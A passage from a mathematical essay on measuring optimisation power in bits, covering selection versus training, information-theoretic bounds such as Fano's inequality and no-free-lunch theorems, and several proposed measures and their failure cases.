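Wentworth also has a theory of why institutions mostly select people anyway, rather than train them. A systematic training programme needs a test to show whether it is working. Once an institution has a test, it can use it to pick people who already have the skill, which takes fewer resources than training as long as the selection doesn't need many bits.

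If skills are independent, simple arithmetic shows that the number of candidates needed for selection grows exponentially with the number of skills. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* assumes that training time grows only linearly, and most of the objections in the replies question that assumption. One commenter asked whether training scales linearly within a single skill, so that going from 4 bits to 8 takes no longer than reaching 4. Wentworth called this a good point and said his argument was mainly about adding independent skills. Improving one person further in a single skill might be different.

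Others doubted that training can achieve much, because they thought ability depends heavily on genes. A sympathetic reviewer wrote that training programmes in rationality and AI research seemed to have worked mostly by selecting people. But a commenter cited the finding that one-to-one tutoring raises students by about two standard deviations. If so, it moves a median student into the top 2.3% of untutored students, which is equivalent to 5.5 bits. An employer would have to test about 44 people on average to find someone that good. The discussion didn't settle how the effort of training grows, because nobody in it had data on people trained in many skills.

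Several people also objected to the exponential half of the argument, saying that skills are correlated, mainly through general intelligence. Wentworth replied that an employer can select for general intelligence first, but that skills are then roughly independent within the selected group, so the exponential growth returns. Another commenter argued that candidates do most of the selecting themselves, so employers never have to consider 99.999% of people. This would save an employer 16.6 bits of testing but wouldn't raise the ceiling, because the people who rule themselves out still count towards the world's population.

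A different reply does affect the ceiling. If a well-paid job requires an unusual combination of skills, people will learn that combination to get it. In the notation for policies, this changes p. The job then requires fewer bits because people have already trained at their own expense.

Selecting hard on a test also favours people who cheat on it, and Wentworth considers this a major reason not to rely on many bits of selection. He grants that training programmes have the same problem, but thinks they offer more chances to examine the results and try again.

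The most practical suggestions combine the two methods or divide the work. An employer who needs 30 bits could select for the 10 that are hardest to teach, which takes about a thousand candidates, and then teach the other 20. A team can replace a single person if its members can share the task. Finding one person in the top eighth for ten independent skills takes about a billion candidates, while finding ten specialists, each in the top eighth for one skill, takes about 80, or eight for each skill, by the same arithmetic as the groups of switches.

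### Power and effort

It seems odd to credit two searches with the same optimisation power if one takes 21 trials to reach a result and the other takes a million to reach the same result. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power*, complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials, or for how many of them have to happen one after another. He thought it mainly reflected the size of the problem space and asked why anyone would call it a "power". He preferred to compare optimisers by the cost of a solution, the time it takes to find, or the number of trials. He pointed out that if resources aren't counted, the best algorithm is usually to try everything.

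Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a related objection under *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. A very simple program can therefore score a huge number of bits without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg thought only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, could deny this.

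Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an extreme example. Outputting ten million identical bits counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, because only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify. Outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song is obviously harder for a programmer, but it counts as fewer bits of optimisation because far more outputs qualify.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person immediately thinks of a short program for it. Someone who had to try random outputs, knowing only whether each one passed, would find it harder than the song. This is correct. The number of bits determines the average number of blind trials needed, but not how hard the task is for someone who understands the problem's structure.

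This doesn't help someone who wants to compare abilities. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems with the same chance of a lucky solution: subtraction, and finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A program that solves both kinds quickly is clearly more capable than a desk calculator, but solving a single problem of either kind counts for the same number of bits.

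In the same discussion, one participant replied to Tyler's point about exhaustive search that the measure already includes resource limits, because it scores the outcome an agent achieves. An agent that needs a thousand years to finish its search but has only one year achieves nothing. Tyler answered that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would then get different scores, so somebody has to specify the time. They nearly agreed that the score makes sense for a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, but not for an algorithm in the abstract.

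If each trial of the switches takes one second, a random search that keeps its best result has a 54% chance of scoring at least 17 within ten minutes. Trying all the settings in order guarantees a perfect board within 12 days, and testing one switch at a time guarantees it within 21 seconds.

A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted confusing power and effort for years. Power, in this sense, is what other people observe when a mind changes the world, regardless of how it searches. Effort depends on the search method and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the work each round takes. This distinction resolves most of the dispute, because Yudkowsky was measuring power, while Tyler and Legg wanted a measure that also accounted for effort.

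Yudkowsky's measure of intelligence does take effort into account, because it divides optimisation power by the resources used. In *Optimization* he objects to researchers who would measure an AI's intelligence by its memory and processing power, because these are resources and belong in the denominator. On his measure evolution is stupid, since it needs millions of species and vast stretches of time to do what human engineers do with far less.

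The ratio depends on the target as well as the method. For blind trials on the board, it is about 0.12 bits per trial for a score of 15, 0.0025 for 18 and 0.00002 for 20. It falls as the target gets harder because bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials. A fair comparison needs either a fixed target or a curve that shows how many bits each optimiser achieves for each amount of resources.

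Counting time instead of trials raises another difficulty. In *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of the post, a reader suggested measuring bits per second. Someone replied that this would make the score proportional to clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* questioned whether dividing by resources always makes sense. Something is a resource only if an agent could have used it for another goal, so efficiency matters for intermediate goals. But when all of an agent's ultimate goals are considered together, there is no other goal to save resources for. A ranking of outcomes that reflects everything the agent wants already accounts for the resources the agent used.

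## How much information the halvings require

Setting all twenty switches to "up" makes twenty halvings and takes no knowledge of the board, but it scores only 10 on average if every combination of correct positions is equally likely. To choose halvings that lead to a good score, an optimiser needs information about which positions are correct. To be certain of success, it needs at least as much information as the required bits b(t).

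### The information bound

Now suppose the correct positions, which were fixed until now, are an unknown fact, F, so the target set depends on F. On the board, F is one of 2^20 equally likely lists of positions. Any fixed setting scores 18 or better for 211 of these lists, so it succeeds with probability 211/1,048,576, or 2^-12.28. In general, let 2^-b be the highest probability that any fixed policy has of being in the target set.

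An optimiser can beat this only if the policy it chooses, A, depends on F. The *mutual information* between the two measures how strongly it does:

I(F;A) = Σ P(f, a) log₂ [P(f, a) / (P(f) P(a))].

Here P(f, a) is the probability that the fact is f and the optimiser chooses a, and P(f) P(a) is what that probability would be if the choice were independent of the fact. Mutual information is therefore the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from the independent one.

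The mutual information also equals the average number of bits by which seeing the policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the fact. *Entropy*, H(F) = −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f), measures this uncertainty and is 20 bits for the board. If an optimiser sets ten particular switches correctly and the rest by coin flip, an observer who sees the setting learns ten correct positions. Ten bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 10 bits.

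To derive the bound, compare the real optimiser with an imaginary one that chooses each policy just as often but without regard to the fact. The real one succeeds with probability s. The imaginary one succeeds with probability at most 2^-b, because no fixed policy does better. The KL divergence between the two situations is I(F;A), and sorting all the cases into successes and failures cannot increase it. The steps that gave the lower bound on KL divergence earlier then give

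I(F;A) ≥ s·b − h(s).

When s = 1, this becomes I(F;A) ≥ b. Guaranteeing a score of 18 or more requires at least 12.28 bits of information about the correct positions, and guaranteeing a perfect score requires all 20. Getting a perfect score half the time requires at least 9 bits.

The classical version is Fano's inequality, which applies to guessing exactly one of M equally likely possibilities. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains that the error can be small only if the information revealed is close to the prior uncertainty, log M. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) extends the inequality to any criterion that sorts answers into successes and failures. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a version for events that may overlap, with h(s) rounded up to one bit. The board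 requires this version because the same setting can score 18 for many different lists of correct positions.

With ten bits of mutual information, an optimiser can score at least 18 with a probability of up to 86%. It reaches this limit if it picks a random passing setting 86% of the time and a random failing one otherwise. Ten halvings allow at most 20.6%. The limits differ because mutual information, like KL divergence, is an average.

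The stricter limit returns if the optimiser learns about the fact only through a message with 2^k possible values. It then has one plan for each message. Each plan would succeed with probability at most 2^-b, so the optimiser succeeds with probability at most 2^k × 2^-b. A ten-bit message about the board therefore allows at most a 20.6% chance of success, and each further bit can at most double that chance.

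Information is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who learns the correct position of every switch and then sets each one the wrong way has 20 bits of mutual information with the board but scores 0.

An optimiser cannot have more information about the fact than its observations contain. One blind trial for a score of 18 yields less than 0.003 bits on average, so such a search takes thousands of trials.

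Knowledge that the optimiser has from the start lowers b instead of counting towards I. If each switch's correct position is "up" nine times out of ten, b for a score of 18 is again only 0.56.

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, handles prior knowledge differently. He proves that a search succeeds with probability at most (I + D + 1)/b, where I is the mutual information between the target set and the data the search can use. D measures how far the possible target sets depart from a random draw among all sets of the same size. In his example, a classifier has to label 100 test cases with fewer than ten mistakes. Only about one in 2^59 of the possible labellings is good enough, so training data with 30 bits of information about the labels would allow a success probability of at most 31/59, or 53%. (His formula also admits exactly ten mistakes, which would lower the 59 bits to 56.)

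He reaches this figure by taking D to be zero, which cannot be right for this target because the acceptable labellings all lie close to the true one, whereas a random set would be scattered. The 211 passing settings on the board cluster in the same way, which makes D about 2,870 bits and puts his limit far above 100%. The bound s·b − h(s) avoids this problem because it uses only the success rate of a fixed policy. It supports his 53% if every labelling is equally likely to be the true one.

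### Searching without information

If the mutual information is zero, s cannot exceed 2^-b. A search that tests several candidates receives some information, but this helps only if the results for the tested candidates are evidence about the untested ones.

Wolpert and Macready proved the original no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. If every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, all searches that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a search that always moves towards lower scores, which on average finds the maximum as quickly as one that moves towards higher scores.

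The theorem holds because, under this assumption, every untested candidate's score has the same probability distribution, regardless of the scores already observed.

Igel and Toussaint later showed that the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates never changes the probability of an assignment. The board with a score display does not meet this condition, because flipping one switch always changes the score by exactly one, and almost every shuffle of the scores would break that rule. This regularity lets someone find the perfect setting in 21 trials.

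If the display lights up only for the perfect setting, the condition does hold. There is then one assignment for each possible location of that setting, and all are equally likely. Every search that doesn't repeat itself needs 524,288.5 trials on average.

A fixed search can still do well on a few targets. Suppose all targets are equally likely and the search succeeds on average with probability 2^-b. If it succeeded with probability at least s on more than a share

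2^-b / s

of the targets, those targets alone would push its average above 2^-b. For a score of 18 on the board, a search that ignores the correct positions can have an even chance on at most 422 of the 1,048,576 possible lists. A coin toss between two very different settings achieves this, because each setting passes for 211 lists.

Montañez proves this for a search's average success per query, counting each combination of target and data once. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to other measures, such as the success of the final query alone.

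Montañez stresses that favourable problems are a small proportion of all problems, whichever distribution holds in the real world. But a distribution can put most of its probability on a few problems, and a search that suits those problems then usually succeeds. His count also includes every problem with misleading data, however unlikely such data may be in practice.

### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks introduced a measure, *active information*, for how much better a search does than a random draw. In the notation used here, it is

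log₂(s / p(G)) = b(t) − log₂(1/s).

An optimiser that fixes ten switches correctly and leaves the others to chance scores 18 or better 5.5% of the time. This is 272 times the rate for random settings, so its active information is 8.09 bits. Rearranging the earlier bound on halvings shows that active information is never more than k, which is ten here.

Restated in bits, Montañez's result is that a fixed search has at least j bits of active information on at most one in 2^j problems. He calls this conservation of information, because locating a problem on which the search gains j bits takes at least j bits.

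Dembski is an advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He and Marks applied active information to computer simulations of evolution and argued that the simulations succeed because their programmers supplied information about the target. Dembski has argued that evolution in nature would need a comparable source of information, and he takes this as support for design.

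Critics object to the comparison with a random draw from all conceivable problems. In nearly all of those problems, the performance of a slightly changed genome would be unrelated to that of the original. In the physical world, similar organisms usually do about equally well, so natural selection can improve them step by step. Nobody has shown that the laws of nature were drawn at random from a set in which such regularities are rare.

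This criticism seems right. A probe that lands in a crater and rolls to the bottom reaches the lowest point far more often than a randomly placed one, so it has high active information. Gravity and the shape of the ground account for all of this advantage. The measure compares a success rate with chance, so it gives the same number whether the advantage comes from a designer or from a slope.

### When simple problems are likelier

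Everitt and colleagues replace the assumption that all problems are equally likely with one that favours simple problems. Their *universal distribution* gives each assignment of scores a probability proportional to 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This is roughly the chance that a general-purpose computer would produce that assignment if coin flips determined its program.

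They prove that some searches then do better than others, provided there are enough candidates. Consider assignments in which one candidate scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the first candidate on the list scores 1, a short program can describe the assignment however long the list is. With N candidates, at least one of the other positions takes log₂ N − 1 bits or more to describe. Putting the 1 at that position gives an assignment with the same scores but a different probability, so the exact condition for no free lunch fails. A search can gain by testing easily described candidates first.

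Everitt and colleagues also prove that the gain is limited, since the average number of tests needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to N. If a search is computable, a program can simulate it and place the maximum at the candidate that the search tests last. This program is only slightly longer than the search itself, so it keeps a fixed share of the probability however large N becomes. The same limit applies to searches that no computer could run, because problems with a single high-scoring candidate together keep a fixed share of the probability, and the position of the maximum in these problems can be as unpredictable as before.

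These shares may be tiny, since the guaranteed share is about 2^-100 for a search that takes 100 bits to describe. Rare failures can also dominate the average. If a search finds the maximum at once in all but one in a million problems and tests every candidate in the rest, its average still grows in proportion to N. The theorem is therefore compatible with very good performance on most simple problems.

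### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a single bit of observation can unlock. He measured bits of optimisation by how much control a system has over the outcome. The system receives a random goal and acts, and the number of bits is the highest mutual information between the goal and the outcome that any way of acting can achieve.

Wentworth's smallest example works like a lamp that is on when two switches are in different positions. One switch is set at random, and a person sets the other. The person can choose whether the lamp is on if they see the random switch first, but otherwise the odds are even whatever they do. One bit of observation therefore gives one bit of control, and Wentworth conjectured that it could never give more.

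The conjecture is false. Suppose a 50-bit password guards a channel that carries a million bits. Someone who guesses the password gets through once in 2^50 attempts and controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it controls the full million. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), by a forum author who writes as dr_s, gives "arbitrarily many" as the general answer to how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. Its example is a rule under which the rest of an action, which can be any length, becomes the outcome if the first part matches an observed key.

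Suppose a one-bit key locks a channel of 1,000 bits. Someone who guesses the key gets through half the time, and so controls about 500 bits on average. Someone who sees the key controls all 1,000, so one bit of information adds about 500 bits of control. A longer channel would make the gain larger.

This is consistent with the rule that one observed bit can at most double the chance of success, because getting through every time instead of half the time is exactly a doubling. The two results use different counts of bits.

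Suppose someone already knows the correct positions of all twenty switches, but a lock with two possible keys controls the board. The right key sets the switches to the positions she chooses, and the wrong key sets them at random.

| | Perfect board | KL divergence, bits | Largest increase, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the key | 50% | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Sees the key | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Seeing the key doubles the largest factor by which she raises any setting's probability, which adds one bit, but it adds 11 bits to the KL divergence. KL divergence multiplies the difficulty of the target by how often she reaches it, so doubling the success rate on a very difficult target adds many bits. The doubling is what matters for whether the optimiser will reach a given performance level.

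The key is also useful only to someone who already knows a lot. A reader of dr_s's post commented that the 40-bit password to a rich player's account in an online game is of little use to someone who knows nothing about the game. dr_s tries to count this background knowledge in the post. He models the world as a string of N bits that changes by reversible steps, because the basic laws of physics are also reversible. Each rule has to specify which bits it acts on, and writing down one position takes about log₂ N bits.

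In a world of a million bits, specifying a position takes 20 bits. One kind of rule compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others, so it names four positions and takes 80 bits. Swapping 1,000 pairs takes 80,000 bits of rules if each is written separately, far more than the 1,000 bits of outcome they control. But if the positions follow in sequence, a loop can describe them all in about 90 bits. The knowledge always takes more bits than the optimisation it makes possible when written out in full, but compression can reduce it to far fewer. Because real laws of nature are highly regular, dr_s doubts that any strict limit holds in practice.

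In this model, an agent that does not know a share u of the operations gradually loses control. The number of bits it can still rely on after t operations falls as e^(−ut/N), where N is the total number of bits. With a million bits and 1% of the operations unknown, the agent loses half of its control after about 69 million operations.

### Reducing entropy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in 2004 for controllers that try to make the state of a system more predictable. Let X be the state beforehand, A the controller's action and Y the state afterwards. A *blind* controller acts without any information about X. The theorem is

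H(X) − H(Y) ≤ R + I(X;A),

where R is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve, starting from any distribution over initial states. Each bit of reduction beyond R requires at least one bit of information about the state.

Suppose the twenty switches start in random positions and a person can only flip them. Flipping switches without seeing them leaves them as random as before, so R is zero. If she can see ten switches, she can flip the ones that are down so that all ten end up in the "up" position. She has then reduced the entropy by ten bits using ten bits of information, the most that the theorem allows. If she could instead push each switch up directly, she would need no information, and R would be 20.

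The proof starts by fixing the action. The controller is then in effect blind, so the entropy can fall by at most R from whatever distribution of states goes with that action. Averaging over actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ R, where H(X|A) is the entropy of X that remains once A is known. Replacing H(X|A) with H(X) raises the left-hand side by exactly I(X;A). Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) cannot raise it, because knowing A never increases the average uncertainty about Y.

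The proof also shows why R has to allow for any initial distribution, which makes the theorem weaker than it first appears. Suppose the one-bit lock has 1,000 random bits behind it, all of which become zero if the controller picks the right key. A guess reduces the entropy by 500 bits and seeing the key reduces it by 1,000, so one bit of information appears to add 500 bits to the reduction. The theorem still holds because R is 1,000, the reduction a blind controller would achieve if the key were always the same. For systems like this lock, the theorem therefore allows a single observed bit to add far more than one bit to the reduction.

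Lower entropy does not guarantee good performance. Someone who sees ten switches and sets them all to "down" reduces the entropy by ten bits even if "down" is the wrong setting.

### What an optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much learning which policy is optimal reveals about an unknown environment. The environment has n states, with m actions available in each. Its rules are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A policy chooses one action for every state, so there are m^n policies.

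Their answer is exactly

n log₂ m bits.

With 20 states and two actions this is 20 bits, as for the perfect setting of twenty switches.

The proof divides the space of possible environments into regions, one for each policy, containing the environments in which that policy is optimal. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which another is, so all the regions have the same volume. The set of environments in which two policies tie has zero volume, because a tie requires an exact coincidence between the transition probabilities. Learning which of the m^n equally likely regions contains the environment therefore gives log₂ m^n = n log₂ m bits.

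The result requires a deterministic policy that has no memory and sees the full state. The reward may depend only on the state and must differ between at least two states. Harwood and colleagues cover rewards averaged over time, discounted rewards and totals over a fixed period. If that period is a single step, every state must also be a possible starting point, since otherwise some of the policy's choices would never matter. All environments must be equally likely beforehand, or at least relabelling the actions must not change how likely an environment is.

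The last condition affects the figure most. The environment determines the optimal policy, apart from ties, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the optimal policy. With m^n policies, this is at most n log₂ m, and it reaches that value only if every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Suppose that in each of 20 states, independently, the first of two actions is better nine times out of ten. The mutual information is then only 9.4 bits instead of 20, because an observer could have guessed most of the optimal actions in advance.

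The uniform distribution also rules out states in which the choice of action makes no difference, which are common in real environments. An optimal policy can take any action in such states, so its actions there may reveal nothing about the environment.

The general bound gives the same figure for an optimiser that always finds the optimal policy. Under the conditions above, any fixed policy is optimal with probability m^-n, so b is n log₂ m, and the optimiser needs at least that many bits of information. The bound also applies to imperfect policies, a case that Harwood and colleagues leave for future work. If no fixed policy comes within a chosen margin of the optimum in more than a fraction 2^-b of environments, an optimiser needs at least b bits to always come within that margin.

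Even 20 bits describe only a very small part of an environment with 20 states and two actions, which has 760 independent transition probabilities, each a real number. The result also implies nothing about how the agent stores the information, since a plain table of actions would contain the same number of bits.

### Loss over a distance

Wentworth also argued that bits of optimisation can be lost but not gained as an optimiser's effects spread. Suppose an optimiser affects one part of the world, that part affects a second, the second affects a third, and so on, with no other connection between the optimiser and the later parts. The KL divergence between the distribution of a part's states with the optimiser and the distribution without it never rises from one part to the next.

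This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same process to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use it in their proof of Fano's inequality.

For example, someone sets twenty switches perfectly, and a faulty wire copies each position to a second board with a 10% chance of error. A third board copies the second in the same way. If the switches would otherwise be random, the perfect first board has 20 bits, the second has 10.6 and the third has 6.4.

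The lock does not contradict this claim. With 1,000 bits behind a one-bit key, the person's action consists of 1,001 bits, and she can choose all of them whether or not she sees the key. Seeing the key only determines how much of that control reaches the other side of the lock.

In a discussion of the claim, one reader objected that it depends entirely on what would replace the optimiser's output if there were no optimiser. Suppose a player enters 10,000 bits into a computer game. If the reference is random input, every possible input has probability 2^-10,000, so whatever the player brings about had at least that probability of happening anyway. The reader thought this needed no theorem. But a game that nobody is playing receives no input, and compared with that, any input has infinitely many bits, so the limit on later stages is infinite too. Someone suggested using the habits of a player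 who isn't trying to win as the reference, but nobody had a method for finding that distribution.

The objection is right about the first stage, where the limit can be trivial, but noise can make the comparison useful at later stages. Suppose an untouched board has all its switches in the wrong position, and someone sets them all correctly. The KL divergence at the first board is infinite, because the untouched board would never be in that state. It falls to 50.7 bits after one faulty copy and to 28.0 bits after a second.

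## Constructed cases in which the measure misleads

The number of bits that someone is credited with for setting a board depends on how the board would have looked otherwise. In small constructed cases, this can make the number badly misleading when people use it to compare optimisers, detect them or assign credit for results. The bounds on halvings are unaffected, because they hold for every reference distribution p.

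### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the board gets ten more switches. All ten start off, and the score is zero if any of them is on. Someone who ignores them and gets 18 of the original twenty right has done no more than before. But if p is uniform over all 2^30 settings, her result now measures 22.28 bits instead of 12.28, because only one setting in 1,024 leaves the new switches off. If p is uniform over only the settings that leave them off, the result still measures 12.28 bits.

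Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar case in 2012 and credited Tim Tyler with the point. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. With a ten-digit printer this counts as 33.2 bits, and with a twenty-digit printer as 66.4 bits, even though the larger printer adds only worse options.

Listing good options more than once lowers the measured optimisation power. Choosing the one good dish on a menu of four counts as 2 bits. If the restaurant lists that dish in four sizes, four of the seven entries are good, and choosing one of them counts as only 0.81 bits.

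With infinitely many options, the number of bits can depend entirely on the choice of p. Suppose an agent prefers larger whole numbers and reaches one million. Infinitely many numbers are larger and only finitely many are smaller, so counting gives the result zero bits. The same result scores 999,999 bits if p gives each whole number n from 1 upwards the probability 2^-n, but 19.9 bits if p gives n the probability 1/(n(n + 1)).

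*Mathematical measures of optimization power* (Altair, 2012) asks whether "in the absence of an optimiser" means removing the optimiser's matter or leaving it in place and assuming it does nothing. One reader suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network connection, the baseline distribution p would then make all possible signals equally likely. This separates skill from physical power, since a person whose arm is paralysed by a damaged nerve can send the same range of signals as everyone else.

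Altair replied that random signals can be very destructive. Random use of a car's controls makes it swerve and hit things, whereas an empty parked car stays still. If one random sequence in a thousand leaves the car undamaged, the empty car scores about 10 bits. He also pointed out that a forest fire has no clear output to randomise.

The alternative is to take p from what would happen by default. Armstrong noticed that this is difficult because a complete description of the world includes the optimiser, so a world with the optimiser is never identical to one without it. Comparing the two requires deciding which differences to ignore.

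An observer's own expectations cannot serve as p either. Suppose a passenger's friend drives her to the airport through ten junctions, with three ways to go at each and only one correct route. Random turns would succeed once in 59,049 tries, so the arrival scores 15.8 bits. But if the passenger is 99% sure that her friend knows the way, it scores only 0.01 bits by her expectations. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would then be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Altair answered that the measure is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimiser. This is the right reading, but it requires the passenger to ignore her friend's competence and still use what she knows about the roads, which she can do only if she already knows which part of the world is the optimiser.

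### Favouring simple policies

Hubinger suggested that a general measure should use a universal prior, which gives simple policies more weight than complicated ones. The number of bits then grows with the complexity of the policy needed to achieve a result.

A universal prior fixes a fault in how the measure treats repeated tasks. Suppose a player picks a number from 1 to 10 and scores that many points. Picking 8 has an optimisation power of 1.74 bits, because three of the ten numbers are at least as good. If she picks 8 in each of ten rounds, she scores 80 points. Random picks score at least 80 only 0.28% of the time, so her optimisation power rises to 8.47 bits, and it would keep rising without limit over more rounds. A universal prior prevents this because it gives the rule "always pick 9" a fixed probability, and that rule does better than hers however long the game lasts. If the rule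 takes c bits to write down, her optimisation power never goes much above c bits.

The same prior answers the complaint that a string of ten million identical bits counts as almost ten million bits of optimisation. A very short program can print the string, so under this prior it would count as perhaps a few dozen bits.

The repair has drawbacks. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. Simplicity in this sense can also differ from what people mean by the word. One reader of Hubinger's proposal observed that if someone in a very simple universe writes a policy in a prominent place, a short program can generate that universe and point to the place, so the policy counts as simple even if it fills trillions of pages.

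Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, noted that Yudkowsky's definition with a universal prior is essentially a version of her own measure, *goal-directed intelligence*, with a fixed goal and unlimited computation. She argued that comparisons between different goals must correct for the complexity of the utility function.

Suppose a method works equally well for every goal and takes 100 bits to write down, plus a description of the goal. The program then has 120 bits for a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, and 600 bits for a goal that takes 500. Any better program would usually have to contain the goal too, so the measure assigns roughly 120 and 600 bits to the two results. Hubinger's test of whether a training procedure serves all goals equally would therefore find a large difference, even though the method serves both goals equally well. Hubinger agreed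 with Kosoy's correction for the complexity of the goal. A reader asked whether the correction meant adding that complexity to the bits, but in this example it has to be subtracted, which leaves 100 bits for both goals.

Subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal also removes the bits that an observer gains by choosing the goal after seeing the result. In Yudkowsky's example of thirty coin flips, the string scores 30 bits, but describing it also takes about 30, so the difference is about zero.

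The correction can go too far on the board, however. If the correct positions follow no pattern, listing them takes 20 bits. A score of 18 is worth 12.28 bits under a uniform p, so the corrected value is 12.28 − 20 = −7.72 bits. A negative value is reasonable for an observer who has to infer the goal from the final setting, because the setting alone is poor evidence for it. It makes no sense as a measure of achievement when everyone knows the correct positions from the start.

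### Results of unequal value

Armstrong's main example has eight equally likely results, worth 0 to 7 points. The best result scores 3 bits, and it would still score 3 bits if its value rose to ten trillion points. This is the maximum score, because the other seven results are all worse. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more extreme case, an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads. The AI can score no more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

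The measure misleads more when results are uncertain. Suppose an optimiser reaches the best of the eight results half the time and the fourth-best the other half. These results score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the average is 2 bits, the same as for the second-best result. The gamble is far better than a certain second place if the best result is worth ten trillion points and the second-best is worth 6, but far worse if the second-best is worth ten trillion minus one. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no number based on it alone can be right in both.

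Armstrong considered counting every possible gamble as a separate option. But if all gambles are equally likely under p, the gamble that is certain to give the best result has probability zero and gets infinitely many bits. Averaging would then give infinitely many bits even to a gamble that has a tiny chance of the best result and almost always gives the worst.

On the board, the optimiser that sets all the switches correctly half the time and at random otherwise averages 15 points and about 10.6 bits. One that always scores exactly 17 points averages 9.6 bits. Averaging the bits therefore ranks the first optimiser higher, even though it has a lower average score and is less likely to reach 17.

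*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (Bagiński, 2024) argues that a ranking of states is not enough to compare agents whose results are uncertain. Bagiński contrasts an agent that reaches the best or third-best state, each half the time, with one that reaches the second-best or fourth-best. If the second agent's chances are also even, the ranking is enough to show that the first agent is better, because the best state beats the second-best and the third-best beats the fourth-best. But if the second agent reaches the second-best state 90% of the time, which agent is better depends on how far apart the states are in value.

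He also objects that someone has to choose when to measure. Suppose Anna has all 20 switches right after five minutes but only 12 after ten, while Ben has 17 right both times. Anna is ahead if we measure at five minutes or compare their best results, while Ben is ahead if we measure at ten minutes or compare their worst. Requiring that the state never get worse would exclude any plan that accepts a temporary loss. In a comment on the draft, Altair wrote that he never combines results over time, because a good later state makes earlier ones irrelevant, but someone would still have to choose the final moment.

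Bagiński suggests that one could convert each state into bits and add them up over time, but he notes that this turns optimisation into reward maximisation. It also makes p part of the preferences. Anna earns 20 bits after five minutes and 1.99 after ten, for a total of 21.99, while Ben's total is 19.20. Anna therefore has the higher total in bits, although she averages 16 points and Ben averages 17.

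### Measures that use the size of the difference

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that takes account of how much better one result is than another. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they propose weighting each result by its utility above the worst one. Where the original measure uses the probability of doing at least as well as result x, theirs uses the fraction

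Σ p(y)(U(y) − U_min) over results y at least as good as x, divided by Σ p(y)(U(y) − U_min) over all results.

The number of bits is again minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction. Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them does not change the fraction, which is essential because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary.

They reject the proposal because it depends on the worst result included, even if that result cannot happen. The table shows this for three equally likely results. The last column adds a fourth result, with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero.

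| Utilities | Result reached | Ranking only, bits | Weighted, bits | Weighted, with the impossible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 10 | Second-best | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0, 9, 10 | Best | 1.58 | 0.93 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 10 | Second-best | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0, 1, 10 | Best | 1.58 | 0.14 | 1.58 |

In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, inventing a very bad result raises the score back towards that of the plain ranking, because next to it all the other results have almost the same weight. They are wrong to write that it can make the score arbitrarily low, but their objection still holds, since an impossible result shouldn't affect the score. The weighting also fails in the case that motivated it. They wanted the second-best of three results to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best, but it scores zero bits whether its utility is 9 or 1, because the worst result has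 no weight.

Wentworth proposed a measure based on description length. It assigns each result a code, and each additional point of utility makes the code one bit shorter. An optimiser that raises expected utility therefore shortens the average description of the world. But the number of bits saved is just the number of points gained. Moving the board from 15 to 18 saves 3 bits if each switch counts as one point, and 6 bits if each counts as two.

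Altair's 2012 proposal divides the rate at which expected utility changes by the absolute value of expected utility. For a single step, a rise from 10 points to 15 gives 0.5. If every score starts with a 100-point bonus, the same rise gives 0.045. Altair defended a natural zero, at which an optimiser has no resources left to act with. A reader suggested dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the available options instead. In the board example this gives 5/√5 = 2.24, whatever the unit or the zero point.

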